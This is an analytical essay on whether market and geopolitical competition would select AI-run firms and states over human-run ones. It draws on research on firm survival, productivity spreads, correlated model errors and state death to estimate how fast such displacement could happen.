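| 1% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

When 1 per cent survive, human-run firms are about two and a half times as likely to survive as AI-run ones. In a large market where copies of the survivors fill the empty places, human-run firms would outnumber AI-run firms by 99 to 1 within five rounds. With equal spreads, AI-run firms reached 99 to 1 instead, in 17 rounds. If half of all firms survive, AI-run firms still take over, in about 65 rounds.

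In the last two columns, AI-run firms have the wider spread of results and are more than four times as likely as human-run firms to survive the harshest cut. Human-run firms do better only if more than 69 per cent of firms survive, because their steadier results keep them out of the bottom places.

The two types do equally well when the cut-off, measured in each type's own spread, is this far above its average:

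edge / (human-run spread − AI-run spread)

In the first example this is 1/(12 − 10), or 0.5. If the edge were $5 million instead of $1 million, the result would be 2.5, and human-run firms would do better only if fewer than 0.6 per cent of firms survived. A wider spread can therefore make up for a small edge fairly easily, but it can make up for a large one only when very few firms survive.

In *Exploration and exploitation*, the organisation theorist James March (1991) studied the same trade-off in contests for first place. He showed that an organisation with a single rival gains from any increase in its average performance, and the spread of its performance makes no difference. The spread matters more as the number of rivals grows, and with infinitely many rivals the average becomes irrelevant. In a contest to avoid the lowest places, a wide spread is a handicap.

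March applied this to computers. He thought that more data and more detailed analysis often improve the reliability of decisions faster than their average quality. Such technology would help a firm avoid finishing last but could lower its chance of finishing first. Against 99 human-run rivals, an AI-run firm with an edge of 0.1σ came first about 1.3 per cent of the time. If delegation also narrows the spread of its results by a tenth, the figure falls to about 0.7 per cent, below the 1 per cent the firm would have had without delegating.

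Delegating to AI could also make results more variable. March noted that a new technology can raise both the average and the variability of results while people are still learning to use it. An AI-run firm might avoid most careless mistakes but occasionally make an enormous one. We therefore can't predict which type of firm a harsh rank rule favours from the average advantage alone.

### Firms that choose their risks

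Firms can also choose how widely their results vary, for example by betting everything on one product. March expected weaker competitors to give up some average performance for a better chance of an exceptional result, which would force stronger ones to gamble too.

Hvide and Kristiansen (2000), in *Risk Taking in Selection Contests*, examined how risk taking affects the quality of the winner. In their main example, half the potential contestants are able. Playing safe gives able contestants a good result and the others a mediocre one. Gambling gives either the best possible result or the worst, and it succeeds 25 per cent of the time for able contestants and 20 per cent for the others. The contestant with the best result wins, and ties are broken at random.

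With two contestants, everyone plays safe, because a less able contestant is more likely to win by playing safe and meeting a less able rival than by gambling. An able contestant wins 75 per cent of the time. With three, facing only less able rivals is too unlikely, so the less able gamble while the able still play safe, and an able contestant wins only 66.5 per cent of the time. The working paper prints 48.5 per cent, but the winning chances it gives for individual contestants imply the higher figure. With infinitely many contestants, everyone gambles, and an able contestant wins 56 per cent of the time.

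A larger share of able contestants can have the same effect. If that share rises from half to just over three fifths, the less able start to gamble even with only two contestants, and the chance of an able winner falls from 75 to about 74.5 per cent. Fang and Noe (2018), in *Less competition, more meritocracy?*, likewise find that tougher competition leads contestants to take more risks, which weakens the link between ability and success. If able contestants represent AI-run firms, a harsher contest could therefore reduce their advantage.

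Risk can also replace effort. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) describes a 2002 result by Hvide in which two rational contestants first choose high risk and then make little effort. High risk makes the outcome depend more on luck and less on differences in effort, so both contestants have less reason to try hard.

In their contest for survival, Cedar and Dogwood each gave up control worth about $80 million. Suppose both can first double the spread of their profits to $100 million. Delegation then helps each firm only half as much, so each stops after giving up control worth $20 million. Each still has an even chance of surviving. In this case, recklessness would preserve human control, although it might harm the firms' customers and creditors.

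### Extreme luck

So far, luck has followed a normal distribution, in which extreme results are rare. If the distribution has a longer tail, the survivors of many rounds may be little better than the firms that closed.

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, simulated 50 firms, half of them skilled at the start. A skilled firm performs one unit better than an unskilled firm with the same luck, and each firm's luck is fixed for life. In every period the worst-performing 10 per cent close, and each newcomer has an even chance of being skilled. When luck is normally distributed, the skilled share keeps rising. When the distribution of luck has a tail so long that it has no finite standard deviation, the share rises at first but then falls back towards half.

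This is because an extra unit of skill matters less at higher scores when luck is long-tailed. In that case, two thirds of new firms that score above 1 are skilled, but only 53 per cent of those that score above 10. Nearly all firms that score above 10 got there by luck, and most would have got there without the extra unit of skill. With normally distributed luck, the skilled share rises with the score, from 76 per cent of firms above 1 to 94 per cent of those above 3.

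This decline requires luck that lasts. When Denrell and colleagues redrew luck in every period, the skilled share rose even with the long tail, because each period was a new test. Early luck can last if success leads to more success. Warwick Business School's *Why following the market leader might not be your best business strategy* gives the example of Microsoft, which gained its first foothold through an introduction to IBM's chairman and then kept customers who needed compatible software.

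Denrell and Liu showed in 2012 that the top performers can be less able, on average, than those just below them. If AI-run firms are the skilled type in such a market, long and harsh selection moves their share of the survivors back towards their share of the entrants. A manager who wants to know whether delegation works would then learn more from moderately successful firms than from the most successful one.

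Long-tailed luck also changes who has most reason to improve. In *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (2018), Drugov and Ryvkin find that when extreme luck is rare, an employer with a fixed prize budget gets the most effort by giving it all to the winner. With some long-tailed distributions, the employer does best by giving the same prize to everyone except the worst performer. The top performers are then so far apart that a little more effort seldom changes their order, while near ties are common at the bottom. Under such luck, closing only the worst firm would create more pressure to delegate than keeping only the best.

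### When AI-run firms fail together

AI-run firms may also have good or bad luck at the same time, especially if they all rely on the same model. Suppose that in nine years out of ten the model works well and AI-run firms earn $3 million more than human-run ones on average. In the tenth year it makes the same costly mistake at every AI-run firm, and they earn $17 million less. Their average edge over the ten years is still $1 million a year. Other luck is independent across firms and gives both types a spread of $10 million.

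Ten of the 1,000 firms are AI-run at first. Half of all firms survive each year, and copies of the survivors replace the rest. The number of AI-run firms grows by about 24 per cent in each good year, but the bad year eliminates 91 per cent of them, so about six are left after ten years. If each firm instead had an independent one-in-ten chance of failure every year, the number would grow to about 30.

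A shared weakness like this holds AI-run firms back mainly while they are few. If 990 of the 1,000 firms are AI-run, they mostly compete with each other, and half of them survive even the bad year because the places must be filled. The ten human-run firms do well that year but lose ground in the other nine years, and about two are left after ten years.

A zero-profit threshold does not guarantee that half the firms survive. In the bad year, about 38 per cent of AI-run firms would make a loss and close, compared with 2 per cent of human-run ones. If every firm in the market were AI-run, about 380 would close at once.

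Shared luck also gives AI-run firms fewer chances to come first. When 50 of 100 firms were AI-run with an edge of 0.1σ and independent luck, one of them won about 56 per cent of the time. If all 50 had the same luck, they would come first about one time in forty, because they would share a single draw while the 50 human-run firms each got their own.

Real language models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

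Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old models. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from different questions and because any group of forecasters tends to err together when something unlikely happens.

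Using several models may give less protection than comparing them in pairs suggests. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 per cent that the correlations between pairs implied. Those failures covered only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

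Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for what happens when many users average out their luck. If N users each have a spread of σ and the average correlation between their luck is ρ, the variance of their average luck is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks toward zero as N grows, but the second doesn't. With 500 firms and a spread of $10 million, independent luck would move the average by only about $0.45 million in a typical year. If the firms' luck had a correlation of one half, the average would move by about $7 million, far more than an edge of $1 million.

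Ross and colleagues found a correlation of roughly one half among the trading decisions of seven models, after removing the part of each decision that responded to a gap between price and true value. The correlation was higher between more capable models. In their simulated markets, adding more AI traders with accurate information kept prices closer to true values. But when every trader read the same false commentary saying that the asset was worth 25 to 30 per cent less than its true value, pricing errors in a market of only AI traders rose to five to seven times the baseline.

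Firms that behave alike could also lose money in markets that reward being different. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues in which human players made different choices from one another when the payoffs rewarded it, but language models kept making similar ones. A human-run firm might survive in such a market because its AI-run rivals crowd into the same business.

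None of these experiments measured whether whole firms fail together. Two firms can use the same model with different data, customers and checks, and one may catch an error that ruins the other. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) also warns against judging shared algorithms by a quick analogy with crop failure, and argues that the usual objections to them are weaker than critics suppose.

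### When harming a rival is as good as improving

In Lazear and Rosen's contest, only the gap between the two workers' output counts, so lowering a rival's output by one unit helps a worker as much as raising their own by one unit. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), Lazear models workers who can sabotage each other. A bigger difference between the prizes encourages sabotage as well as effort, which gives employers a reason to keep pay more equal.

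For either Cedar or Dogwood, reducing the rival's average profit by $1 million is worth $5.6 million, the same as raising its own by $1 million. Cedar would therefore gain by spending up to $5.6 million on a lawsuit, smear campaign or price cut that cost Dogwood $1 million.

The incentive to sabotage rivals is much weaker when there are many competitors. In a market of 1,000 firms, a firm that harms one rival bears the full burden of doing so, but the other 998 firms also benefit. Gambling, by contrast, becomes more attractive as the number of competitors grows.

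In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989), Schaffer argues that Friedman's case for the survival of profit maximisers can fail when firms have market power, meaning their own decisions affect the price. A firm may then do something that lowers its own profit but lowers its rivals' profits more, which Schaffer calls spiteful behaviour.

Suppose Cedar and Dogwood sell the same product. The price in dollars is 130 minus their combined output in thousands of units. Human-run Cedar spends $10 to make each unit, and AI-run Dogwood spends $9.

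| | Cedar's output | Dogwood's output | Price | Cedar's profit | Dogwood's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 39,700 | 40,700 | $49.67 | $1.57m | $1.65m |
| Cedar expands, Dogwood doesn't react | 60,000 | 40,700 | $29.33 | $1.16m | $0.83m |
| Cedar expands, Dogwood maximises profit in response | 60,000 | 30,500 | $39.50 | $1.77m | $0.93m |
| Both try to finish ahead | 60,000 | 60,500 | $9.50 | −$0.03m | $0.03m |

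If both firms maximise profit, Dogwood earns about 5 per cent more and survives when only one firm can. If Cedar floods the market, it loses about $0.4 million, but Dogwood loses twice as much and Cedar finishes first. If Dogwood then cuts its output to protect its profit, it falls further behind. To get ahead again, it has to flood the market too. It then finishes first because its cost is lower, but almost all the profit is gone.

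Under a zero-profit threshold, both firms survive the first three cases, so the $0.4 million Cedar gives up in the second does not help it survive. Spite helps a firm in this example only because its survival depends on finishing ahead of the other.

Firms can reach the same outcome without intending any harm, by copying whoever earns most. Suppose both firms have a cost of $10 a unit, and each makes 40,000 units and earns $1.6 million. One of them tries 41,000. Its profit falls by $1,000, but its rival's falls by $40,000. The firm that expanded now earns more than its rival, so the rival copies it. Fernando Vega-Redondo analysed this process in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (1996). In the long run, all firms choose the output that would maximise profit if they had no influence on the price. With these costs, the price falls to $10 and neither firm makes a profit.

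That result assumes that firms have identical costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) proved in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that it fails if costs differ even slightly. In the duopoly, if both firms make 60,000 units and Dogwood's cost is $9, Dogwood can cut its output to 59,000 and still earn more than Cedar. Cedar then copies the cut, and the price rises. Imitation can therefore raise or lower output, and in theory the firms spend some time at every possible shared output level. When Apesteguia and colleagues ran the experiment with people, however, the original prediction still described the markets well.

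## How strongly markets select among firms

The calculations so far used invented values for the spread, the edge and the closure rate. Economists have measured the spread and the closure rate in real industries, and how much faster the better firms grow. The edge is harder to estimate because few companies have yet handed their main decisions to AI. But we can still get some idea of how long elimination would take by combining these measurements with a wide range of guesses for the edge.

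### How far apart firms are

Economists usually compare firms by productivity, the amount they produce from a given amount of input. Labour productivity counts only workers as input, while total factor productivity also counts machinery, buildings and often materials. Economists often summarise the spread within an industry with the 90–10 ratio, which divides the productivity of the firm at the 90th percentile by that of the firm at the 10th. Chad Syverson's 2011 survey *What Determines Productivity?* gave an average ratio of 1.92 for total factor productivity in US manufacturing, which means the plant at the 90th percentile makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as the plant at the 10th.

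The logarithm of this ratio is 0.65, and those two percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart in a normal distribution. Dividing 0.65 by 2.56 gives a standard deviation, σ, of about 0.25 on a logarithmic scale, so a plant one standard deviation above the average is about 28 per cent more productive than the average plant.

Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, used 2 million yearly observations of US plants between 1981 and 2010 and found wider spreads on the same scale, about 0.40 in high-tech manufacturing and 0.37 in the rest. A plant one spread above its industry's average was about one and a half times as productive as that average. For labour productivity, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, found average spreads of 0.50 to almost 0.60 among 36,144 manufacturing firms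 in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. A spread of 0.60 corresponds to a 90–10 ratio of about 4.6.

These conversions assume a normal distribution, but *Levels of structural change* warns that the productivity distribution has such long tails that the usual measures of its spread are unreliable.

If σ is 0.40, an AI-run firm that is 10 per cent more productive than its human-run rivals has an edge of 0.24σ and would outperform any one of them about 57 per cent of the time. Decker and colleagues estimate that 60 to 70 per cent of a plant's lead or lag carries over to the next year, so real plants fall somewhere between the earlier extremes of yearly luck and fixed quality.

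### Which firms close

*Firm Exit and Financial Frictions* (Bornstein and Castillo-Martinez, 2026) uses confidential census data to calibrate a model of US firms. In the model, 9.3 per cent of firms close each year, but only 5.0 per cent would close without obstacles to borrowing and lending. Nearly half of the closures therefore depend on debt and access to credit. A heavily indebted firm can close while a less productive rival with savings survives.

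Young and small firms close most often. Research that Dosi and colleagues cite finds that about half of new firms close within five years, an average of about 13 per cent a year. Decker and colleagues report that large national chains in US retail have entry and exit rates about a fifteenth of those of single-shop firms. If most AI-run firms are start-ups, many will fail because they are young, and those failures won't be good evidence against delegation.

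In the US plant data, less productive plants were more likely to close, although this link weakened after 2000. A crisis can reverse the link. Gerth, Briggs and Diaz (2025) found that highly productive British firms left the market in disproportionate numbers after the global financial crisis, while new firms were less productive than average and did not catch up.

The link between productivity and survival is also hard to measure, because most records give a plant's revenue but not its prices. A factory that makes bricks cheaply and passes the saving on to customers earns less per brick, so it looks less efficient than it is. A factory with loyal customers can charge more, so it looks more efficient than it is. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries with separate data on prices and quantities. They found that physically efficient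 plants charge lower prices, and that earlier research had understated how much efficiency and demand each matter for survival because it mixed their effects. They also found that young producers charge lower prices than established ones, so revenue figures make young producers look less efficient than they are.

A human-run firm with higher costs than its AI-run rivals can survive if enough customers prefer it. Estimates based on revenue, including those of Decker and colleagues, may therefore understate how strongly markets select for pure efficiency.

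### Do productive firms grow faster?

Friedman expected profitable firms to gain resources and expand. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues tested both steps of this argument in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, using data from about 1990 to 2004 on French and Italian manufacturers with at least 20 employees. More productive firms were clearly more profitable. But productivity typically accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation in growth, and profitability for about 5 per cent. Among textile weavers and machine-tool makers in 2004, firms at every level of productivity grew at about the same average rate.

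Dosi and colleagues used a method that gives more weight to lasting differences between firms. In the four countries they studied, productivity explained between 14 and 19 per cent of the variation in sales growth in the median industry. They still call selection weak, and think their method is more likely to overstate the effect of productivity than to understate it. Selection was no stronger in Britain and the United States, where they had expected freer markets to select more strongly against inefficient firms.

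Selection can be fast even when productivity explains little of the variation in firms' growth, because the percentage explained also depends on how much luck affects growth. In a large market under the proportional rule, luck cancels out, and how quickly more productive firms take over depends on how much extra growth a given productivity advantage brings. British firms' growth rates had a standard deviation of about 40 per cent. If productivity explains 14 per cent of the variation, firms with a productivity record one standard deviation better grew roughly 15 percentage points faster. If such a lead lasted, it would transform an industry within a few decades.

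Dosi and colleagues found, however, that the effect does not last, because almost all of it came from changes in productivity rather than its level. Their typical estimates imply that a firm that becomes 10 per cent more productive sells about 2 per cent more that year. If it keeps the advantage without increasing it, its growth then returns to normal. A constant productivity advantage would therefore give AI-run firms a one-time gain in sales, not a market share that grows every year.

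Decker and colleagues, by contrast, found that the level of productivity predicts growth. They measured how much faster employment grew over the following year at a plant one standard deviation above its industry's average productivity than at an average plant. They counted plants that closed as having lost all their jobs, so the figures combine growth and survival.

| Plants | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
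|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech, firm under five years old | 13 points | 16 points | 9 points |
| Other manufacturing, firm under five years old | 10 points | 9 points | 6 points |
| High-tech, older firm | 6 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| Other manufacturing, older firm | just over 5 points | just over 5 points | just under 5 points |

The two studies differ in ways that might explain the disagreement. Dosi and colleagues measured the sales of whole firms, had US data only for listed companies, and could not identify closures. Decker and colleagues measured jobs at individual plants, including small ones.

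Growth leads and selection intensity are directly comparable because both measure how quickly a small edge, in units of the spread, shifts the odds between two types. If the least productive 9.3 per cent of firms closed every year and copies of the survivors replaced them, selection intensity would be about 0.18, equivalent to a growth lead of 18 points per spread. Selection was nearly as strong as this among young high-tech plants in the 1990s, but only a sixth as strong among older high-tech plants in the 2000s.

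A rank or threshold rule would also produce a sharp difference in survival at some level of performance. No similar jump appears in the growth records of continuing firms. Dosi and colleagues found that growth rose with productivity in roughly a straight line. Of the three survival rules, the proportional rule fits this best, but the effect is much weaker than in the five-firm example, where a firm 10 per cent above the average increased its market share by 10 per cent in one round. The US plant data imply a relative gain in jobs of between 0.7 and 4 per cent a year.

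The relationship between productivity and growth may not be linear everywhere. In *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025) found that Canadian firms with middling labour productivity expanded their buildings and equipment faster than both the least and the most productive firms.

### Why the better firms expand less than they used to

Firms' response to productivity has weakened since 2000. Decker and colleagues report that among young high-tech firms, it fell to about half its 1990s peak in manufacturing and to two thirds across the whole economy. The differences between firms did not shrink. In the version they published in 2020, they found that productivity shocks to individual businesses had become more varied, while employment responded less to them.

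They think the most natural explanation is that hiring, firing and reorganising have become more costly. They estimate that the weaker response left private-sector productivity in 2013 about 5 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been.

Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues (2025), in *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe*, found a similar weakening in many of the 19 European countries they studied. The rate at which jobs move between firms fell by 21 per cent on average. Productivity shocks also became less varied in Europe, unlike in the United States. The researchers looked for causes in detailed records from German manufacturers, which include the price of each product. They found that firms that became more productive raised their profit margins more than they used to and switched to methods that needed less labour. The data did not fit an explanation based on higher adjustment costs.

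Both changes matter for delegation. If an AI-run firm uses its advantage to earn a higher margin and leaves its price unchanged, its human-run rivals can stay in business, as with the five invented firms before any of them cuts prices. An AI-run firm might also take customers from its rivals without hiring anyone, so employment figures could miss part of its growth.

### Better decisions without closures

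Competition can also remove bad decisions while the firms that made them stay in business. *Competition and Anomalies Redux* (Huffman, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,170 US dealers of one car manufacturer from 2017 to 2019. Dealers who joined the manufacturer's bonus programme chose between large bonuses for a yearly fee of $40,000 and smaller bonuses for a yearly fee of $20,000. In 20 per cent of the yearly decisions, the dealer's choice turned out to be less profitable than an alternative, by an average of $18,453. Some of these dealers could not have foreseen their sales, but many of the mistakes were predictable from earlier years' sales.

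Dealers with more competitors nearby made better choices. The researchers' model implies a mistake rate of 34 per cent for a local monopoly and 16 per cent under perfect competition. Individual dealers also made fewer mistakes when their markets became more competitive.

Under Alchian's theory, this would happen because dealers who chose badly disappeared. To test this, Huffman and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the dealers that stayed in the data for all three years. The effect of competition hardly changed, so most of the improvement must have come from dealers who changed their behaviour. Three years is a short time for closures to matter, and they might play a larger role over a longer period. But replacing failed dealers with new ones would not have helped much at first, because new dealers made mistakes 33 per cent of the time.

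Even in the most competitive quarter of the sample, 17 per cent of decisions were wrong, and the average mistake cost almost the same as elsewhere. A dealer can evidently survive in a competitive market while making mistakes that cost about $18,000 a year.

Figures for whole industries are consistent with this. Dosi and colleagues divided productivity growth among continuing firms into improvement within firms and shifts of jobs from less to more productive firms. In the median industry, these shifts contributed 10 per cent of the growth in France, 9 per cent in the United States and 6 per cent in Britain. In Germany the contribution was slightly negative. Nearly all of the growth came from firms that changed how they worked, as converted firms do.

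Choosing a bonus contract is much simpler than deciding who runs the company, and a dealer can correct the choice a year later. Conversion is likely to be slower and harder to reverse. Even so, when managers respond to competitors by copying a better method, the spread of that method depends less on firms closing.

### How large the edge might be

Most evidence on how AI affects firms concerns its use as a tool. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected an average gain of 1.4 per cent across firms, but the difference between firms that use AI heavily and those that hardly use it could be larger or smaller than that.

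A company can replace employees with AI without delegating its decisions to AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, mention that the software company Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support agents with AI agents. People may still decide what such a company sells, whom it hires and how much it invests.

Their paper presents a theoretical model of how such replacements affect competitors. In one of their illustrations, AI does a task for 30 per cent of a worker's wage. If the wage is $100, the firm saves $70. The worker loses $100 of income but recovers $30 through new work or benefits. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. With ten equal firms, the one that automates bears only $3.50 of this loss, and the other nine bear the rest.

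If nine of the ten firms automate everything, each gains $38.50 per task before the cost of installing the AI, while the firm that keeps its workers loses $31.50. That loss accounts for almost half of the $70 gap. Losses like these could bring human-run firms closer to a zero-profit threshold even without a price war. However, the model assumes that displaced workers find little new income, and it includes no measurements of firms' profits.

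There is much less evidence on delegation itself. In Anthropic's Project Vend (2025), a Claude model ran a small office shop and lost money. The 15 businesses in the Andon Labs test also lost money. Without similar businesses run by people for comparison, these results are consistent with delegation being either a large advantage or a disadvantage.

### Elimination in years

The calculation therefore has to use assumed edges. The low case is 1.4 per cent, the average gain that executives expect from all kinds of AI. The middle case is 10 per cent. The high case is 50 per cent, which would put the average AI-run firm about level with a US plant that is now one spread above its industry's average.

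The measured growth lead replaces selection intensity in the odds multiplier. Among older high-tech plants in the 2000s, one spread, or 0.40 on the logarithmic scale, went with a lead of 3 percentage points a year. A 10 per cent edge is 0.095 on that scale, or 0.24 spreads, so it adds about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. At that rate, AI-run firms would need about 640 years to go from half of an industry's jobs to 99 per cent.

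| Edge in productivity | Older high-tech plants, 2000s | Young high-tech plants, 2000s | Young high-tech plants, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 4,400 years | 1,500 years | 830 years |
| 10% | 640 years | 210 years | 120 years |
| 50% | 150 years | 50 years | 28 years |
| 1.4% at first, doubling every year up to 50% | 155 years | 55 years | 32 years |

The table assumes that no firm converts, that new human-run firms don't keep entering, and that AI-run firms grow as much as other firms with the same productivity. If AI-run firms start with 1 per cent of the jobs, the times in the first three rows double. The long tails of the productivity distribution affect these times less than they affect the estimate of the spread, because the calculation multiplies by the spread and then divides by it.

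No industry will stay the same for 4,400 years, so the first row mainly shows that an advantage of that size would have no visible effect within a human lifetime. With an advantage of 50 per cent, selection could nearly eliminate human-run firms from a fast-moving industry within a generation.

The history of US retail provides a rough check. Decker and colleagues report that large national chains are about 35 per cent more productive than firms with a single shop. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop firms' share of sales and jobs fell from a half to a third. If a 35 per cent productivity edge had given retailers the same growth lead as it gave older manufacturing plants in the 2000s, firms with several shops would have held between 66 and 76 per cent of the market after thirty years. Their actual share was about 67 per cent.

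Such a close match is partly luck. The measured growth advantages come from a different sector, and not every firm with several shops is a large national chain. The chains also expanded by opening new stores, helped by computers and global supply chains. If the odds kept changing at the same pace, single-shop firms would fall to 1 per cent of the market about two centuries after 1977.

The edge may grow much faster than the retail chains' did. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. A firm whose AI can handle tasks ten times as long does not become ten times as productive, but the trend is a good reason not to assume the edge will stay at its current size. In the last row of the table, the edge passes 10 per cent in the fourth year and reaches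 its limit in the seventh. Elimination in that case takes only slightly longer than if the edge had been 50 per cent from the start, so the edge's eventual size matters far more than its size today.

If Dosi and colleagues are right that only changes in productivity bring growth, AI-run firms would have to keep widening their productivity advantage to keep gaining market share. If the advantage widened by 10 per cent every year, they would take about 240 years to go from half of the market to 99 per cent. To get there in twenty years, they would have to more than triple their relative productivity every year.

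All of these estimates assume that firms will behave as they have in the past. Productive German manufacturers have tended to take higher margins, but an AI-run firm with a very large cost advantage and room to expand could start a price war instead. Firms would then close much faster than the growth leads suggest.

Conversion could also reduce the share of human-run firms faster than selection does. At the earlier example's rate of 5 per cent a year, conversion would take about 76 years to cut that share from a half to 1 per cent. In the table, selection is faster than this only if the edge reaches 50 per cent and the industry's firms respond like young high-tech firms. In an industry of older firms, human-run firms would be very unlikely to become rare within a few decades unless most of them converted or a price war closed them.

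## How strongly international competition selects among states

Firms often go bankrupt, but a state can survive for generations after its army or economy has fallen behind. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) popularized the idea that competition nevertheless selects among states much as it does among firms. Waltz founded neorealism, which explains world politics mainly by the absence of any authority above states.

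Waltz wrote that firms may blunder along while the market sorts out which of them happen to operate intelligently. His argument does not require states to calculate well either. Those that put expedience before ideology and depend little on others tend to survive and prosper, whatever their leaders intended. Waltz described competition as removing states that act unwisely, and "socialization" as leading the others to change their behavior by imitating successful states.

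Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces this reasoning to Alchian, Enke and Friedman, although Waltz's book cites none of them. Like Alchian's theory, the reasoning leaves unclear whether a state only has to be strong enough to defend itself, which is a threshold rule, or has to be among the strongest, which is a rank rule.

### How the territorial state displaced its rivals

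The best-known case of one kind of state replacing others comes from late medieval Europe. *Institutional Selection in International Relations* (Spruyt 1994) compares three forms of government that were competing for the profits of long-distance trade by the early fourteenth century. Sovereign territorial states had fixed borders and one supreme authority inside them. City-states had borders but often no clear internal authority, and city-leagues, such as the Hanseatic League of northern trading towns, had neither. The cities did very well at first, but the territorial state had prevailed by about the mid-seventeenth century.

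The first of Spruyt's three reasons is that a ruler with central authority could stop towns from enjoying common benefits without contributing to them, and could gradually standardise coins, weights and measures. This made trade cheaper and increased the state's capacity to wage war.

The second reason is that a league could not always make its towns keep its promises. If a king lowered tariffs for a league's merchants in return for its agreement not to trade with his enemy, one town might go on trading, and the league might be unable to stop it. A territorial ruler could commit all of his subjects, and other rulers could tell from his borders who those subjects were. Rulers therefore preferred to deal with other territorial states.

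Finally, people in the rival organisations noticed all this and either defected to territorial states or copied them, so much of the change happened through conversion.

The advantage from the second reason is also not constant, because it grows as territorial states become more common. In a system of twenty states, the third territorial state has only two partners that can reliably keep a promise, while the twentieth has nineteen. Delegation to AI could spread in the same way if AI-run states found it easier to check each other's promises, but it could stall if human governments refused to sign treaties with them.

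Even with these advantages, the territorial state took more than three centuries to prevail, and the city-state of Venice remained independent until 1797. The case also provides little evidence about empires. Spruyt starts from the premise that a single European empire was no longer a real possibility by the early fourteenth century, and the Ottoman Empire lasted until 1922. Spruyt does not claim that the territorial state was the best possible solution, and he warns against assuming that an institution arose because of the functions it now performs.

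### What competition allows states to be

Competition might also limit how well states can treat their own citizens, as MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe argue in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). They write, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". They conclude that a technology that seems beneficial can lower well-being if it makes unequal states more competitive.

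An invented example shows how this could happen. The average citizen earns $50,000 a year in equal states and $30,000 in unequal ones. The equal states have slightly stronger armies, with a strength of 100 compared with 90, because their citizens fight and work more willingly. A new technology then raises incomes by 20 per cent in both kinds of state. It also makes rulers less dependent on willing citizens, so the strength of equal states rises only to 110 while that of unequal states rises to 130. If every equal state must now become unequal or lose its independence, its average citizen's income falls from $50,000 to $36,000, even though the technology raises incomes under either system.

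Dafoe suggested farming as a possible historical case in a 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Farming probably made the median person less healthy for a long time and gave rise to inequality and warfare, yet it spread. Dafoe explains such trends by arguing that a group can ignore a new technology only until another group uses it to gain an advantage. The first group must then adopt the technology or lose its resources to the other.

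The outcome in the example depends on whether a strength of 110 is still enough. A state with mountains, reliable allies or nuclear weapons may be able to deter a stronger attacker, and could then keep its equal institutions. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. He added that fear of falling behind an adversary can still strongly motivate reform at home.

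### How often states die

Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) is the standard count of how often states lose their independence. In Fazal's definition, a state dies when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Of 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000, 66 died, about three quarters of them by force.

Almost all the violent state deaths happened before the end of the Second World War. South Vietnam, which disappeared in 1975, is an exception. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, other countries reversed the annexation within seven months. Most recent deaths have been peaceful, such as East Germany's union with West Germany in 1990. Fazal attributes the decline in violent deaths largely to a norm against conquest that the United States supported. In 2022, she argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine put this norm at risk. Despite the norm, a powerful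 state can still overthrow another state's government and leave the state in place.

These figures allow an estimate of how fast conquest could eliminate human-run states. About 50 states died violently in the 130 years to 1945, when roughly 65 existed at a time, so the death rate was about 0.6 per cent a year. Suppose half of all states start out AI-run, every state that dies is human-run, and a copy of a randomly chosen surviving state, of either type, replaces it. At that rate, the AI-run share would take about 115 years to reach 99 per cent.

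At that death rate, no edge could speed up this shift, and a small one would make it far slower. If the weakest 0.6 per cent of states died each year, with luck drawn afresh each year, the shift would take about 2,400 years with an edge of 0.1σ. The death rate has been much lower since 1945. Even four conquests in eighty years, among an average of 150 states, would be only 0.03 per cent a year, and the shift would take about 2,000 years if all the conquered states were human-run.

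However, an average rate can mislead because, as Rendall notes, state deaths cluster around the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars, with long quiet periods between them. A single large war in which AI-run states had a decisive advantage could therefore eliminate many human-run states within a few years.

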